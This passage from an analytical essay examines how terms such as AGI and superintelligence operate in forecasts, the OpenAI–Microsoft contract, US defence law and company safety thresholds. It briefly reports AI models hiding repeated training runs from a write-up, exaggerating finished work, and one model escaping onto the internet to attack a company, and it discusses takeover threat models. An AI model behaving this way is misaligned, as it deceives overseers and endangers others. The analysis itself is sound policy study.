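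Fisher and Severini also describe an early forecast of this kind by the historian Henry Adams. In the 1900s Adams noticed how regularly coal production doubled and proposed a general law of acceleration, which he extended to human thought. He expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Progress has not become infinite, but a modern transformationalist might reply that his date was close to when machines began to do intellectual work.

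These differences easily pass Chalmers's test, because people can state them without using "AGI". But Fisher and Severini go too far in calling such disagreements subjective. Whether progress will accelerate over the next ten years is a factual question, even if nobody has the evidence to answer it yet. Views of history work more like starting assumptions, which have most influence when evidence is scarce and should have less as it accumulates.

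Recent evidence favours people who expected fast progress in capabilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. But short-term accuracy is little help in judging long-term forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as people who expected it later.

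### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two publications from 2025 set out opposing sides of one of the best-known disputes about the future of AI. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to change society greatly, but over decades and under human control.

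The two groups published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* in late 2025, and they agreed on more than the titles of their work suggest. Both accepted that AI would be a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", and that strong AGI would not be normal if it were built and deployed soon. They expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment (making AI reliably do what people intend), and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

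The statement removes much of the dispute over the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI important, and they would no longer call it normal if it had replaced every scientist. Several disagreements would remain even if both sides stopped using "normal", "AGI" and "superintelligence".

| Dispute | The same dispute without the contested words | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI a normal technology? | Both sides expect large but gradual effects from systems well short of human researchers | Words |
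| Is strong AGI near? | When could AI do all AI research without people? | Facts |
| Will there be an intelligence explosion? | Would AI then improve faster and faster without more chips? | Facts |
| Will superintelligence transform the world quickly? | How long would companies and governments take to adopt it, and could they stop it from acting without permission? | Facts |
| Should governments slow AI down? | How much benefit is worth giving up to reduce the chance of disaster? | Facts and values |

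The AI Futures Project's answer to the question about AI research is unusually precise. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029.

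They changed their forecast because of METR's uncertain estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. They calculate that this speedup is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, but other measures are behind the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on their numerical predictions had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They raised this figure to about 75% in July. Both results can be true, because AI could be speeding up research more than expected while results from that research lag behind.

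A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would be strong evidence against the view that AI research will need people for decades. It would not by itself refute Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow and that people can limit what AI is able to do. Testing that view would require watching the following years, and by then some of the most important decisions might already have been made. AI researchers have been divided on what would follow. In 2023, their median estimate was about an even chance that, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years.

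Both groups could agree on all these facts and still disagree about policy. Suppose they accepted a 5% chance of catastrophe, and agreed that a five-year delay would halve it but also postpone new medicines. Their choice would depend on how much weight they gave to people who are ill now, to future generations and to the freedom to develop technology. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about a government official and a venture capitalist, who might accept the same forecast but weigh security and innovation differently.

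Surveys of researchers' preferences do not separate these causes. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The questions differed, so the figures do not show how far opinion has moved. They also do not show whether researchers who want to slow down expect more danger than their colleagues or are less willing to accept the same danger.

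## Disputed terms in contracts, laws and government planning

Researchers can disagree for decades about what AGI means, but if a contract's terms change when AGI arrives, someone eventually has to decide whether it has arrived. Each party may profit from a different answer. OpenAI and Microsoft had such a contract for several years.

### The OpenAI–Microsoft AGI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. Under what became known as the AGI clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the test for whether OpenAI had achieved AGI changed from then on.

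OpenAI's only public definition of AGI at the time was in its 2018 Charter. The vagueness of the phrase "most economically valuable work" mattered little while AGI seemed remote. In a dispute, though, Microsoft would have had good reason to argue that no system yet met the definition, and OpenAI to argue that one did.

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by profit. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This protected the investors, because they would keep their rights until OpenAI had the means to pay them in full. But profit is a poor measure of general intelligence. A company might earn $100 billion from a popular chatbot that needs supervision at every step, while a system that could do most paid work might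 earn little if several rivals sold equally good ones. The test also left room for argument because it reportedly concerned the *ability* to generate profits, which can only be forecast until the money comes in.

In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The announcement did not explain who would choose the experts or what standard they would apply. In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stated that the "contractual definition of AGI" had not changed, but they did not publish it. The panel might therefore have had to apply the $100 billion test or a different one.

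The October agreement also reduced the consequences of declaring AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. If the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would lose exclusivity and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though that access would end in 2030 anyway. Verification would also end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft. The announcement gave no other end date for those payments, so OpenAI still had a financial reason to declare AGI early.

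The companies removed that incentive on 27 April 2026. Under the new terms, which both companies published, OpenAI pays the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total. OpenAI (2026) describes these payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but other companies can now license them too. Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied.

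| Version | What settles the matter | Kind of test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, 2018 | Systems outperform people at most economically valuable work | A concept | No agreed way to measure it |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | A number | Measures earning power, which depends on competitors and prices |
| October 2025 | Experts verify OpenAI's declaration | A judge | Nobody outside knows the standard |
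| April 2026 | Payments end after 2030 and the licence after 2032 | A date | Takes no account of what AI can do |

The date is the only one of these tests that both companies can apply without dispute. When OpenAI's president welcomed the "AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, no payment depended on whether he was right. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI that day would have gone to the panel, and the revenue share would have ended if the panel had confirmed it.

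A date made the contract easier to apply, but it doesn't serve the clause's original purpose of keeping AGI out of an ordinary commercial licence. That exclusion suited OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Microsoft now has a licence through 2032 to OpenAI's models, however capable they become.

### The Pentagon's committee on advanced AI

Congress used the term AGI in a law without defining it. The National Defense Authorization Act sets American defence policy each year, and the fiscal 2026 version contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). One of them, Section 1535, orders the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the country's second-highest military officer. The committee must meet at least every three months, and the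 deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027.

AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, has the full text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The section mentions artificial general intelligence four times in the committee's duties but does not define it. It defines only "artificial intelligence", using a definition from an earlier defence act, and "innovation ecosystem", which appears only in the rule about who may sit on the committee.

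AGI was more central to the original proposal, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), which would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The final law gives the committee a broader name and a broader subject, "advanced artificial intelligence capabilities". Descriptions of the committee still differ. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) uses AGI in its headline, while the summary in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) does not mention AGI.

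The missing definition is less of a problem because AGI is only an example of what the committee must address. Its first duty is to write a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, which it can do without deciding what AGI is. But the systems that fit this description change as new ones are released. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was a future system when the act became law in December 2025 but existed less than nine months later.

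Another of the committee's duties, assessing whether America's adversaries are pursuing AGI, does depend on the definition. Suppose China wants AI to do most of the work in its factories and offices but has no plan to build anything that outperforms top scientists. It would then be pursuing AGI under a definition based on economically valuable work, but not under one that requires AI to match the best experts in every field. The Pentagon could therefore use the same intelligence to tell Congress that China is pursuing AGI or that it isn't.

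The Pentagon had until 1 April 2026 to establish the committee. In March, Senator Jim Banks sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth suggestions for its work in a letter reproduced in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). He wanted the committee to identify the most influential people in Chinese AI, examine China's security practices and study what sabotage of leading models might look like, according to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026), which called the committee "nascent". There appears to be no public account of its meetings or conclusions since then. It may still have been active, because the law requires the Pentagon to publish only the unclassified part of the final report.

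An amendment submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June would make the Pentagon's AI office prepare for "artificial general intelligence and other forms of highly advanced artificial intelligence". The second half of the phrase again lets officials start work without agreeing on what artificial general intelligence means.

### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their reports, websites and other official documents. The order gives the new term an existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. The term therefore includes email spam filters. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order does not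 change existing laws, regulations or contracts.

In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the "Super Intelligence Office". Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the office's mission did not change. The order may be awkward for the steering committee, whose report to Congress is also an official document. If the report has to call all AI "Super Intelligence", the committee will need another term for AI far beyond human ability, which is what most researchers mean by superintelligence.

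Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes their target as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. Under the president's definition, the bill would outlaw even spam filters, but a court would probably use the bill's own definition. Where a law leaves a term undefined, however, courts in many countries rely on its ordinary meaning, and years of official documents about "Super Intelligence" could change that meaning.

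The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", because it is hard to test whether an AI could destroy humanity. These characteristics include being able to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. They are easier to test for, but much weaker systems could have them. In Epoch AI's experiment on AI research, GPT-5.6 Sol repeated training runs to get a lucky result and left this out of its write-up. If that shows a capacity to deceive, the ban might apply to a model that few people would call superintelligent.

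The federal government has not settled on one meaning of Super Intelligence. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition. Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress will reserve the term for models that reach or come close to "the high bar of super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it.

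### RAND's Two Moonshots exercise

Governments may also have to respond to a claim about AGI within days. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, Two Moonshots, in which participants recommended how the president should respond to a crisis. They first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asked for government support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed represented AGI.

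RAND ran the scenario six times. Participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had to act, and that depended on how they defined AGI. For example, the company's system might pass difficult tests but still be unable to work for a week without help. Someone who defines AGI by test results would conclude that AGI has arrived and the government must act at once, while someone who defines it by the ability to replace most workers might think there are still years to prepare.

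Participants' responses also depended on what they believed AGI would lead to. Those who thought the first country to get it would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an agreement with China. Participants also wanted the government to be able to check technical claims for itself. The company in the scenario had an obvious interest in how those claims were judged, just as OpenAI did when it could have ended its payments to Microsoft by declaring AGI.

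This is weak evidence that definitions *cause* people to give different advice. Participants used their own definitions, and someone who already feared China might have favoured a definition that made the situation look urgent. People in the same discussion also influence each other, so the six runs provide fewer independent opinions than there were participants. Every run used the same scenario, which practically forced people to argue about what counts as AGI. A better test would give similar groups different written definitions and compare their recommendations. The exercise does show that people can advise a president without having agreed on what has happened.

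### When a legal threshold stops working

A government that cannot wait for agreement about AGI can regulate something measurable instead. This risks governance misspecification, which Maas describes in his survey for the Institute for Law & AI. A law's wording can fail to match its purpose because lawmakers misunderstood the technology from the start or because it changed later. Both problems are hard to avoid because nobody knows enough early on to choose a good measure, and the wrong one may already be in the law by the time they do.

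America's export controls on fast computers in the 1990s went wrong in the second way. Speeds that double every 18 months rise about 100-fold in ten years, and officials had to raise the speed limit for exports six times in a decade. Each increase spared American companies some pointless restrictions, but it also let adversaries buy faster machines legally. Maas thinks the controls may even have harmed national security by holding back the American computer industry.

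Recent AI laws use a similar measure, the total number of computing operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its strictest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

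These thresholds are attractive mainly because a developer can tell in advance whether a model will cross them. An advanced AI chip might perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take nearly 100,000 chips running for a month, and 10²⁵ would take nearly 10,000. A company planning a training run knows how many chips it will use and for how long, but it cannot test the model's abilities until the model exists.

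But computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, and the relationship between them changes. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by two thirds each year. If a model took slightly more than 10²⁶ operations to train this year, an equally capable one would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year, which is below California's threshold. After a little over two years, an equally capable model would also fall below the EU's threshold.

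A model's performance can also improve after training. For example, Nvidia raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3's public games by changing only the software around the model. California counts the computing power that developers use for later fine-tuning, but this improvement needed no further training. A law based only on training would treat the system the same before and after the change.

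The EU's threshold can also become too broad. It is meant to identify models about as capable as the most advanced ones, but those keep improving while the threshold stays fixed. Over time, it will cover more and more models far behind the most capable ones.

Both laws allow for some of this. The European Commission can change the threshold, and it can apply the rules to a model below it if the model's abilities or reach justify doing so. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. In California, a state agency has to review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. The EU can therefore correct a bad threshold faster, while developers in California can be more confident that the rules will stay the same. Some AI companies base their own safety thresholds on what a model can do, as the next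 section discusses.

### The case for vague terms

Some of these difficulties are reasons to leave a term vague. One reason is that vagueness makes agreement possible. In 2019, OpenAI and Microsoft would have struggled to write an exact test for a technology that nobody had built, and insisting on one might have prevented the deal. Similarly, members of Congress with very different ideas about AGI could all vote for a committee to study it.

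Vague terms also last longer. Maas cites the legal scholar Jonas Schuett, who argues that a good legal definition should be precise and flexible, among other things. These two aims often conflict. "AGI" is imprecise, but it doesn't depend on how engineers build the system, so a law that uses it would still make sense if a new method replaced today's language models. Maas also points out that governments have environmental policies even though people disagree about where "the environment" begins and ends.

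An exact rule is also easier to evade, as the Soviet Union showed with the Outer Space Treaty's ban on weapons "in orbit". A developer could likewise stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations to stay just below California's threshold. A rule that covered any model about as capable as the best ones would be harder to evade, because stopping training slightly earlier would make no difference.

When a document leaves a term vague, someone has to decide later what it means, often when more is at stake. OpenAI and Microsoft put off that decision in 2019, and by 2025 they needed a panel of experts to make it. Vagueness is a much more serious problem for a company that could lose a licence or face a penalty than for a committee that only has to study a subject, where the worst likely result is an unfocused report.

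The EU combines a broad standard with a numerical threshold. Crossing the threshold creates a presumption that the standard is met, which officials and developers can challenge. This gives companies a reasonable idea of whether the rules apply to them.

Courts may insist on more precision in laws that punish people. In the 1990s Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars and required drivers only to keep to a reasonable speed. The state's supreme court overturned a speeding conviction under that rule in 1998 because drivers could not know in advance which speeds were illegal. The next year the legislature returned to a numerical limit, 75 miles an hour on interstate highways.

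## Ways to make a strategic concept precise enough for a decision

Montana's legislature could replace a "reasonable" speed limit with one of 75 miles an hour because everyone already agreed on how to measure speed. AGI and takeoff have no agreed scale, so a strategist has to decide what to measure before choosing a threshold. Philosophers and decision analysts have methods for this, and AI companies have attempted something similar in their safety policies.

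### Explication and conceptual engineering

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used *explication* to mean replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that does the same job better. One of his examples was the move from "warm" to temperature. A metal railing feels colder than a wooden one on the same winter day, but a thermometer gives the same reading for both. In 1950 Carnap listed four requirements for the new concept:

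- Similarity: people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old one.
- Exactness: clear rules govern its use.
- Fruitfulness: it supports many general statements, such as scientific laws.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three requirements allow.

Similarity does not have to be perfect. Many people once counted whales as fish, and biologists made the concept of fish more useful by leaving them out. Exactness alone is not enough. The $100 billion profit test in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was exact and simple, but it did badly on similarity and fruitfulness.

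*Conceptual engineering* developed from Carnap's idea. Aguilera Briones applies it to AGI by asking what purpose the concept has to serve and which candidate definitions can serve it, rather than what AGI "really" means. He adds questions about power: who wrote the definition, who benefits from a given verdict, who certifies and checks the result, and who may revise the rule. A company that would gain from a verdict that AGI has been reached may still write a good definition, but it should not also decide whether the definition has been met.

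The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject. Someone who asks about warmth and receives an answer about temperature may not have learned what they wanted to know. In strategy, this matters most when people carry conclusions from the vague concept to the precise one. Someone who believes that AGI would be dangerous, for example, can't assume the same of whatever system first passes a particular list of tests.

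### The clairvoyant and relevance tests

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, proposed a test for whether a question is clear. The question needs rewriting if a clairvoyant who knew every fact about the past and future, but made no judgments, would have to ask what it meant before answering.

The question "Will AI be able to do a software engineer's job by 2030?" is too vague to answer, because even a clairvoyant would have to ask which engineer, how well and at what cost. A better version would list 100 projects that each took a paid engineer two to four weeks. It would then ask whether, on 31 December 2030, any product on public sale could complete at least 80 of them without human help, for less than the engineers were paid.

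A question can pass this test and still be useless, such as how many words the president will speak on that day. The relevance test is therefore to work out what you would do after each possible answer. If you would do the same thing whatever the answer, it isn't worth finding out. Howard also showed how to calculate the value of an answer, as the difference between how well you expect to do with it and without it.

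Neither test requires that anyone can observe the answer in time. The clairvoyant may know the exact day a secret laboratory automates its research, but a government needs some visible sign of it.

### Three replacements for AGI

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed the milestone of a *self-sufficient AI population* in Planned Obsolescence. The term means AI systems that, with their supporting chips, robots and industry, could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". They would have to repair power stations, mine quartz for silicon wafers, make chips and eventually find substitutes for scarce materials. Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

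The milestone depends on deployment as well as capability. If AI could run every power station but people still ran them, the AI population might not survive without people. Cotra regards this dependence on deployment as an advantage. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate their own work, and expects regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks to delay this by no more than a couple of years. Anyone who expects a much longer delay has a real disagreement with her about the future.

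A single forecast can't show why forecasters disagree. One person might give a low probability because they expect robots to remain clumsy, and another because they expect governments to keep people in charge of power stations. It would be better to ask for two dates, one for when AI could do all the work and one for when it actually does.

The clairvoyant would also need to know what would happen if everyone died, which is harder than knowing what will happen. "Indefinitely" needs to be replaced with a specific threshold, such as "still growing after 50 years". Cotra expects a period when a few people still do scattered tasks and nobody is sure whether AI could manage without them.

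Cotra chose AI self-sufficiency as her milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself too. Although the milestone is useful for forecasting, Cotra warns against waiting for it before taking precautions, because AI could seize power while still relying on people for physical work.

Kokotajlo's *AI-induced point of no return*, the time when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, is much closer to what a strategist wants to know. A research project that takes eight years is probably not worth starting if that point is five years away. But the clairvoyant would ask whose ability counts and how much of it they have to lose. A president might still be able to reduce the risks years after a small charity no longer could. People may also recognise the point only once it has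 passed, so they can plan around an estimated date but can't rely on noticing the point in time to act.

A third option is to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. This is directly relevant to the model in which *r* determines whether progress accelerates, and companies already collect some of the data. But "speeds up" has several meanings, such as higher staff productivity or faster overall progress. In the April 2026 survey, Anthropic's technical staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, while the company estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast. Both could be right, because research also needs computing power.

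| Replacement | Carnap's requirements | Clairvoyant test | Relevance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient AI population | Similar to AGI in breadth; far from simple | Passes if "indefinitely" gets a number and the clairvoyant knows what would have happened | High for forecasts of extinction, but too late for most safety rules |
| Point of no return | Fruitful for planning, but inexact | Fails until someone specifies whose ability counts and how much | High, but with no visible sign |
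| Speed-up of AI research | Exact and fruitful once the baseline is fixed; much narrower than AGI | Nearly passes; progress without AI is an estimate | High for security, low for jobs |

Of the three, the speed-up is the most promising for a decision that has to be made soon, because it is the only one people can track from month to month. None of them replaces AGI for every purpose.

### Company thresholds for AI research

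AI companies have turned "AI that automates AI research" into written thresholds that are supposed to determine their precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets a threshold that is met by either of two conditions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has a "High" threshold and a "Critical" one. OpenAI's models reach High when they help as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the basis of its safety practices. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also covers the replacement of researchers and faster progress.

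| Company | Replacing researchers | Faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Progress is twice as fast as before, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause |
| OpenAI ("Critical") | A "superhuman" research-scientist agent | A new generation of model takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months |
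| Google DeepMind | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | AI has made progress substantially faster, for example twice the 2020–2024 rate |

A company whose progress was three times as fast because of AI would therefore meet Anthropic's threshold for speed but not OpenAI's. Setting the threshold means choosing how much acceleration to accept before taking stronger precautions, and no measurement could show which figure is right.

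An earlier version of Anthropic's condition referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers could take this to mean either twice as much progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers (Anthropic, 2026), so the company rewrote the condition to specify the first meaning. The current policy gives an example. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, together they give a ninefold improvement. Twice the rate of progress means two years' improvement in one year, which is 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

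A precise threshold is of limited use if nobody knows what will happen when a model crosses it. Anthropic made its threshold clearer but loosened its commitment about what would follow. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated research, Anthropic thinks the industry should have security roughly at "SL4", the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, which is meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone, because a company that paused while others continued might leave the world less safe.

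OpenAI's wording also has gaps. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for a superhuman research scientist, although current models are already superhuman at some narrow tasks. Outside organisations evaluated GPT-5.5's biological and cyber risks, but nobody outside OpenAI evaluated self-improvement.

Such gaps matter in practice. In a dispute over OpenAI's separate threshold for hacking, people agreed on much of what had happened but not on whether it met the written standard. In July 2026 Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that an OpenAI model had exploited an unknown vulnerability, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. He thought OpenAI should explain how the threshold worked if this did not count as Critical. But Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*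 (2026) also includes the suggestion that the threshold might require a more severe kind of vulnerability, such as one that gives deep control of an operating system.

A capability threshold needs a rule for doubtful cases. Without one, people can demand proof that a model has crossed the threshold or proof that it hasn't, whichever suits them. OpenAI announced, partly on the basis of expert assessments, that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability in a model newer than GPT-5.6 Sol. Under that standard, the company treats the possibility that a model has crossed the threshold as a reason to respond.

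### How Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.1

In September 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Mythos 5.1 met its threshold for automated research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that it did not. The main evidence was that staff had used the model extensively in their own work, and it did "not seem close" to replacing them, especially the more senior ones. It often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how much of a task it had finished and ignored important instructions.

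Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on CoBench, a newer automated test of AI research. CoBench gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date, and the model has to find the cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. It also scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, although staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic did not run its older tests because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them.

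Anthropic judged the second condition partly by an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, against 160.73 for Opus 5, but the 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5.1 ran from 158.20 to 169.00. The company also used internal measures of its research speed, many of which it removed from its public report. It admits that these measures lag, so it would struggle to detect a very recent acceleration.

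Anthropic therefore still had to use judgment at several points. Staff decided what "close to replacing" a researcher meant, and the company chose the 85% mark. It also had to decide how to treat an earlier jump in the index, when Mythos Preview arrived. Anthropic regards the jump as a one-time gain that left the later pace unchanged. Measuring from before the jump gives a faster rate of progress than measuring from just after it. The policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects, but the main reason in the system card is that the company did "not observe" a sustained one.

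METR spent ten business days on its own assessment and found that Mythos 5.1 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. This supports Anthropic's conclusion, but METR relied mainly on information from the company and did not try to verify whether the model met the threshold.

Anthropic was probably right that the model could not replace its researchers, since even a generous reading of those weaknesses leaves the model far short of them. Its conclusion about speed was less secure. The confidence interval around METR's October estimate of the company's acceleration includes the threshold of 2, so the true figure could be above or below it.

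### RAND's triggers

Governments can use thresholds too. In their study for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend tying plans to "concrete", observable triggers, such as AI that can independently complete software engineering projects lasting several weeks, or AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume advanced AI is a long way off.

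Both examples are much better than "when AGI arrives", but the clairvoyant would still need more detail to judge them. The one about software projects has to specify how difficult the projects are and how often AI must succeed. "More than half" could refer to tasks, hours or wages, and to the work people did before AI or the work they do now. Suppose researchers used to spend 60% of their time writing code and 40% choosing experiments, and AI takes over all the coding. AI has automated 60% of their old work, but if they now spend all their time choosing experiments, it has automated none of their current work.

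Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that experts expected to last for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They conclude that thresholds are hard to choose in advance and that the right response depends on the circumstances. But governments may have done little because they had not committed to act, which could be a reason to set thresholds in advance. One compromise is a trigger that requires officials to make a decision by a deadline but leaves them free to choose the response.

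### A worked example: security at AI laboratories

Suppose a government wants leading AI companies to raise their security to SL4 "before takeoff". The phrase gives no date, and definitions of takeoff cover different periods. The government should first state its purpose, which is to stop a rival from stealing AI that would greatly speed up the rival's own research. For that purpose, world output is irrelevant, as is whether the stolen system counts as AGI.

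The *quantity* is the speed of AI research at the leading company divided by what that speed would be without AI's help. The *indicator* is an estimate of this speed-up, which an independent assessor with access to the company's internal data publishes every three months. In METR's October figures for Anthropic, the speed-up was about 1.7, meaning that AI added about 0.7 years of progress to each calendar year. The other figures in this example are invented.

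To set the *threshold*, officials work backwards. They decide that theft would be unacceptable once the speed-up reaches 4, meaning that AI adds three years of progress a year. The new security takes 18 months to build. If AI's contribution doubles every 12 months, it will grow about 2.8 times in that period. Work therefore has to start when the contribution is about 1.1 (3 ÷ 2.8), which is a speed-up of 2.1.

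| Time for AI's contribution to double | Speed-up at which work has to start |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 |
| 12 months | 2.1 |
| 24 months | 2.8 |

At the fastest growth rate in the table, the government is already late. The calculation also shows a problem with any policy that calls for stronger security when a model crosses a threshold, because the danger may arrive before the security is in place. Anthropic allows for this by suggesting that earlier and easier thresholds might be sensible.

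Officials choose 2.1. The best estimate, 1.7, is lower, which seems to be a reason to wait. But the estimate is uncertain, so they also need the *cost of an error on each side*. Suppose that starting three months too early costs $0.5 billion in extra spending and slower research. Starting three months too late leaves a valuable model exposed for that long, with a 10% chance of a theft that would do $50 billion of damage, for an expected cost of $5 billion. If *p* is the chance that the speed-up has already passed 2.1, the government should start now when:

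*p* × 5 > (1 − *p*) × 0.5

Starting now has the lower expected cost whenever *p* is above about 9%. METR's interval for the total acceleration was 1.5 to 2.8. If AI caused 80% of it, the speed-up is probably between 1.4 and 2.4, and the chance that it is already above 2.1 (*p*) is very roughly 12%. The expected cost is therefore $0.44 billion for starting now (0.88 × 0.5) and $0.6 billion for waiting three months (0.12 × 5). The government should start now, even though its best estimate is that the threshold is still some way off.

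A critic who thought a theft would do only $5 billion of damage would expect waiting to cost just $0.06 billion, and would be right to wait. The two sides would now disagree about how much damage a theft would do, which they can investigate, instead of whether takeoff has begun. By Howard's method, an assessment that settled the question before the decision would be worth up to $0.44 billion.

It is useful to put figures on both the harm from acting too late and the harm from acting too early. Sarma and colleagues note that the first is vivid, while the second is spread out and easy to overlook. They think security policy should assume that advanced AI will arrive relatively soon, but they warn that people can use the possibility of catastrophe to justify almost any precaution.

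The last element is a *review date*. The assessor's estimate is due every three months, but the threshold itself also needs a review, for example on 30 June 2027, because the growth rate and the time needed to build the security may have changed by then. The rule should also cover missing evidence. If a company refuses to share its data, the government could treat the threshold as crossed, so that the company gains nothing by refusing.

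Even this rule does not fully pass the clairvoyant test, because nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI. The government can solve this by making the rule depend on the assessor's published figure, which anyone can look up, but this gives companies a reason to influence the assessor.

### What precision costs

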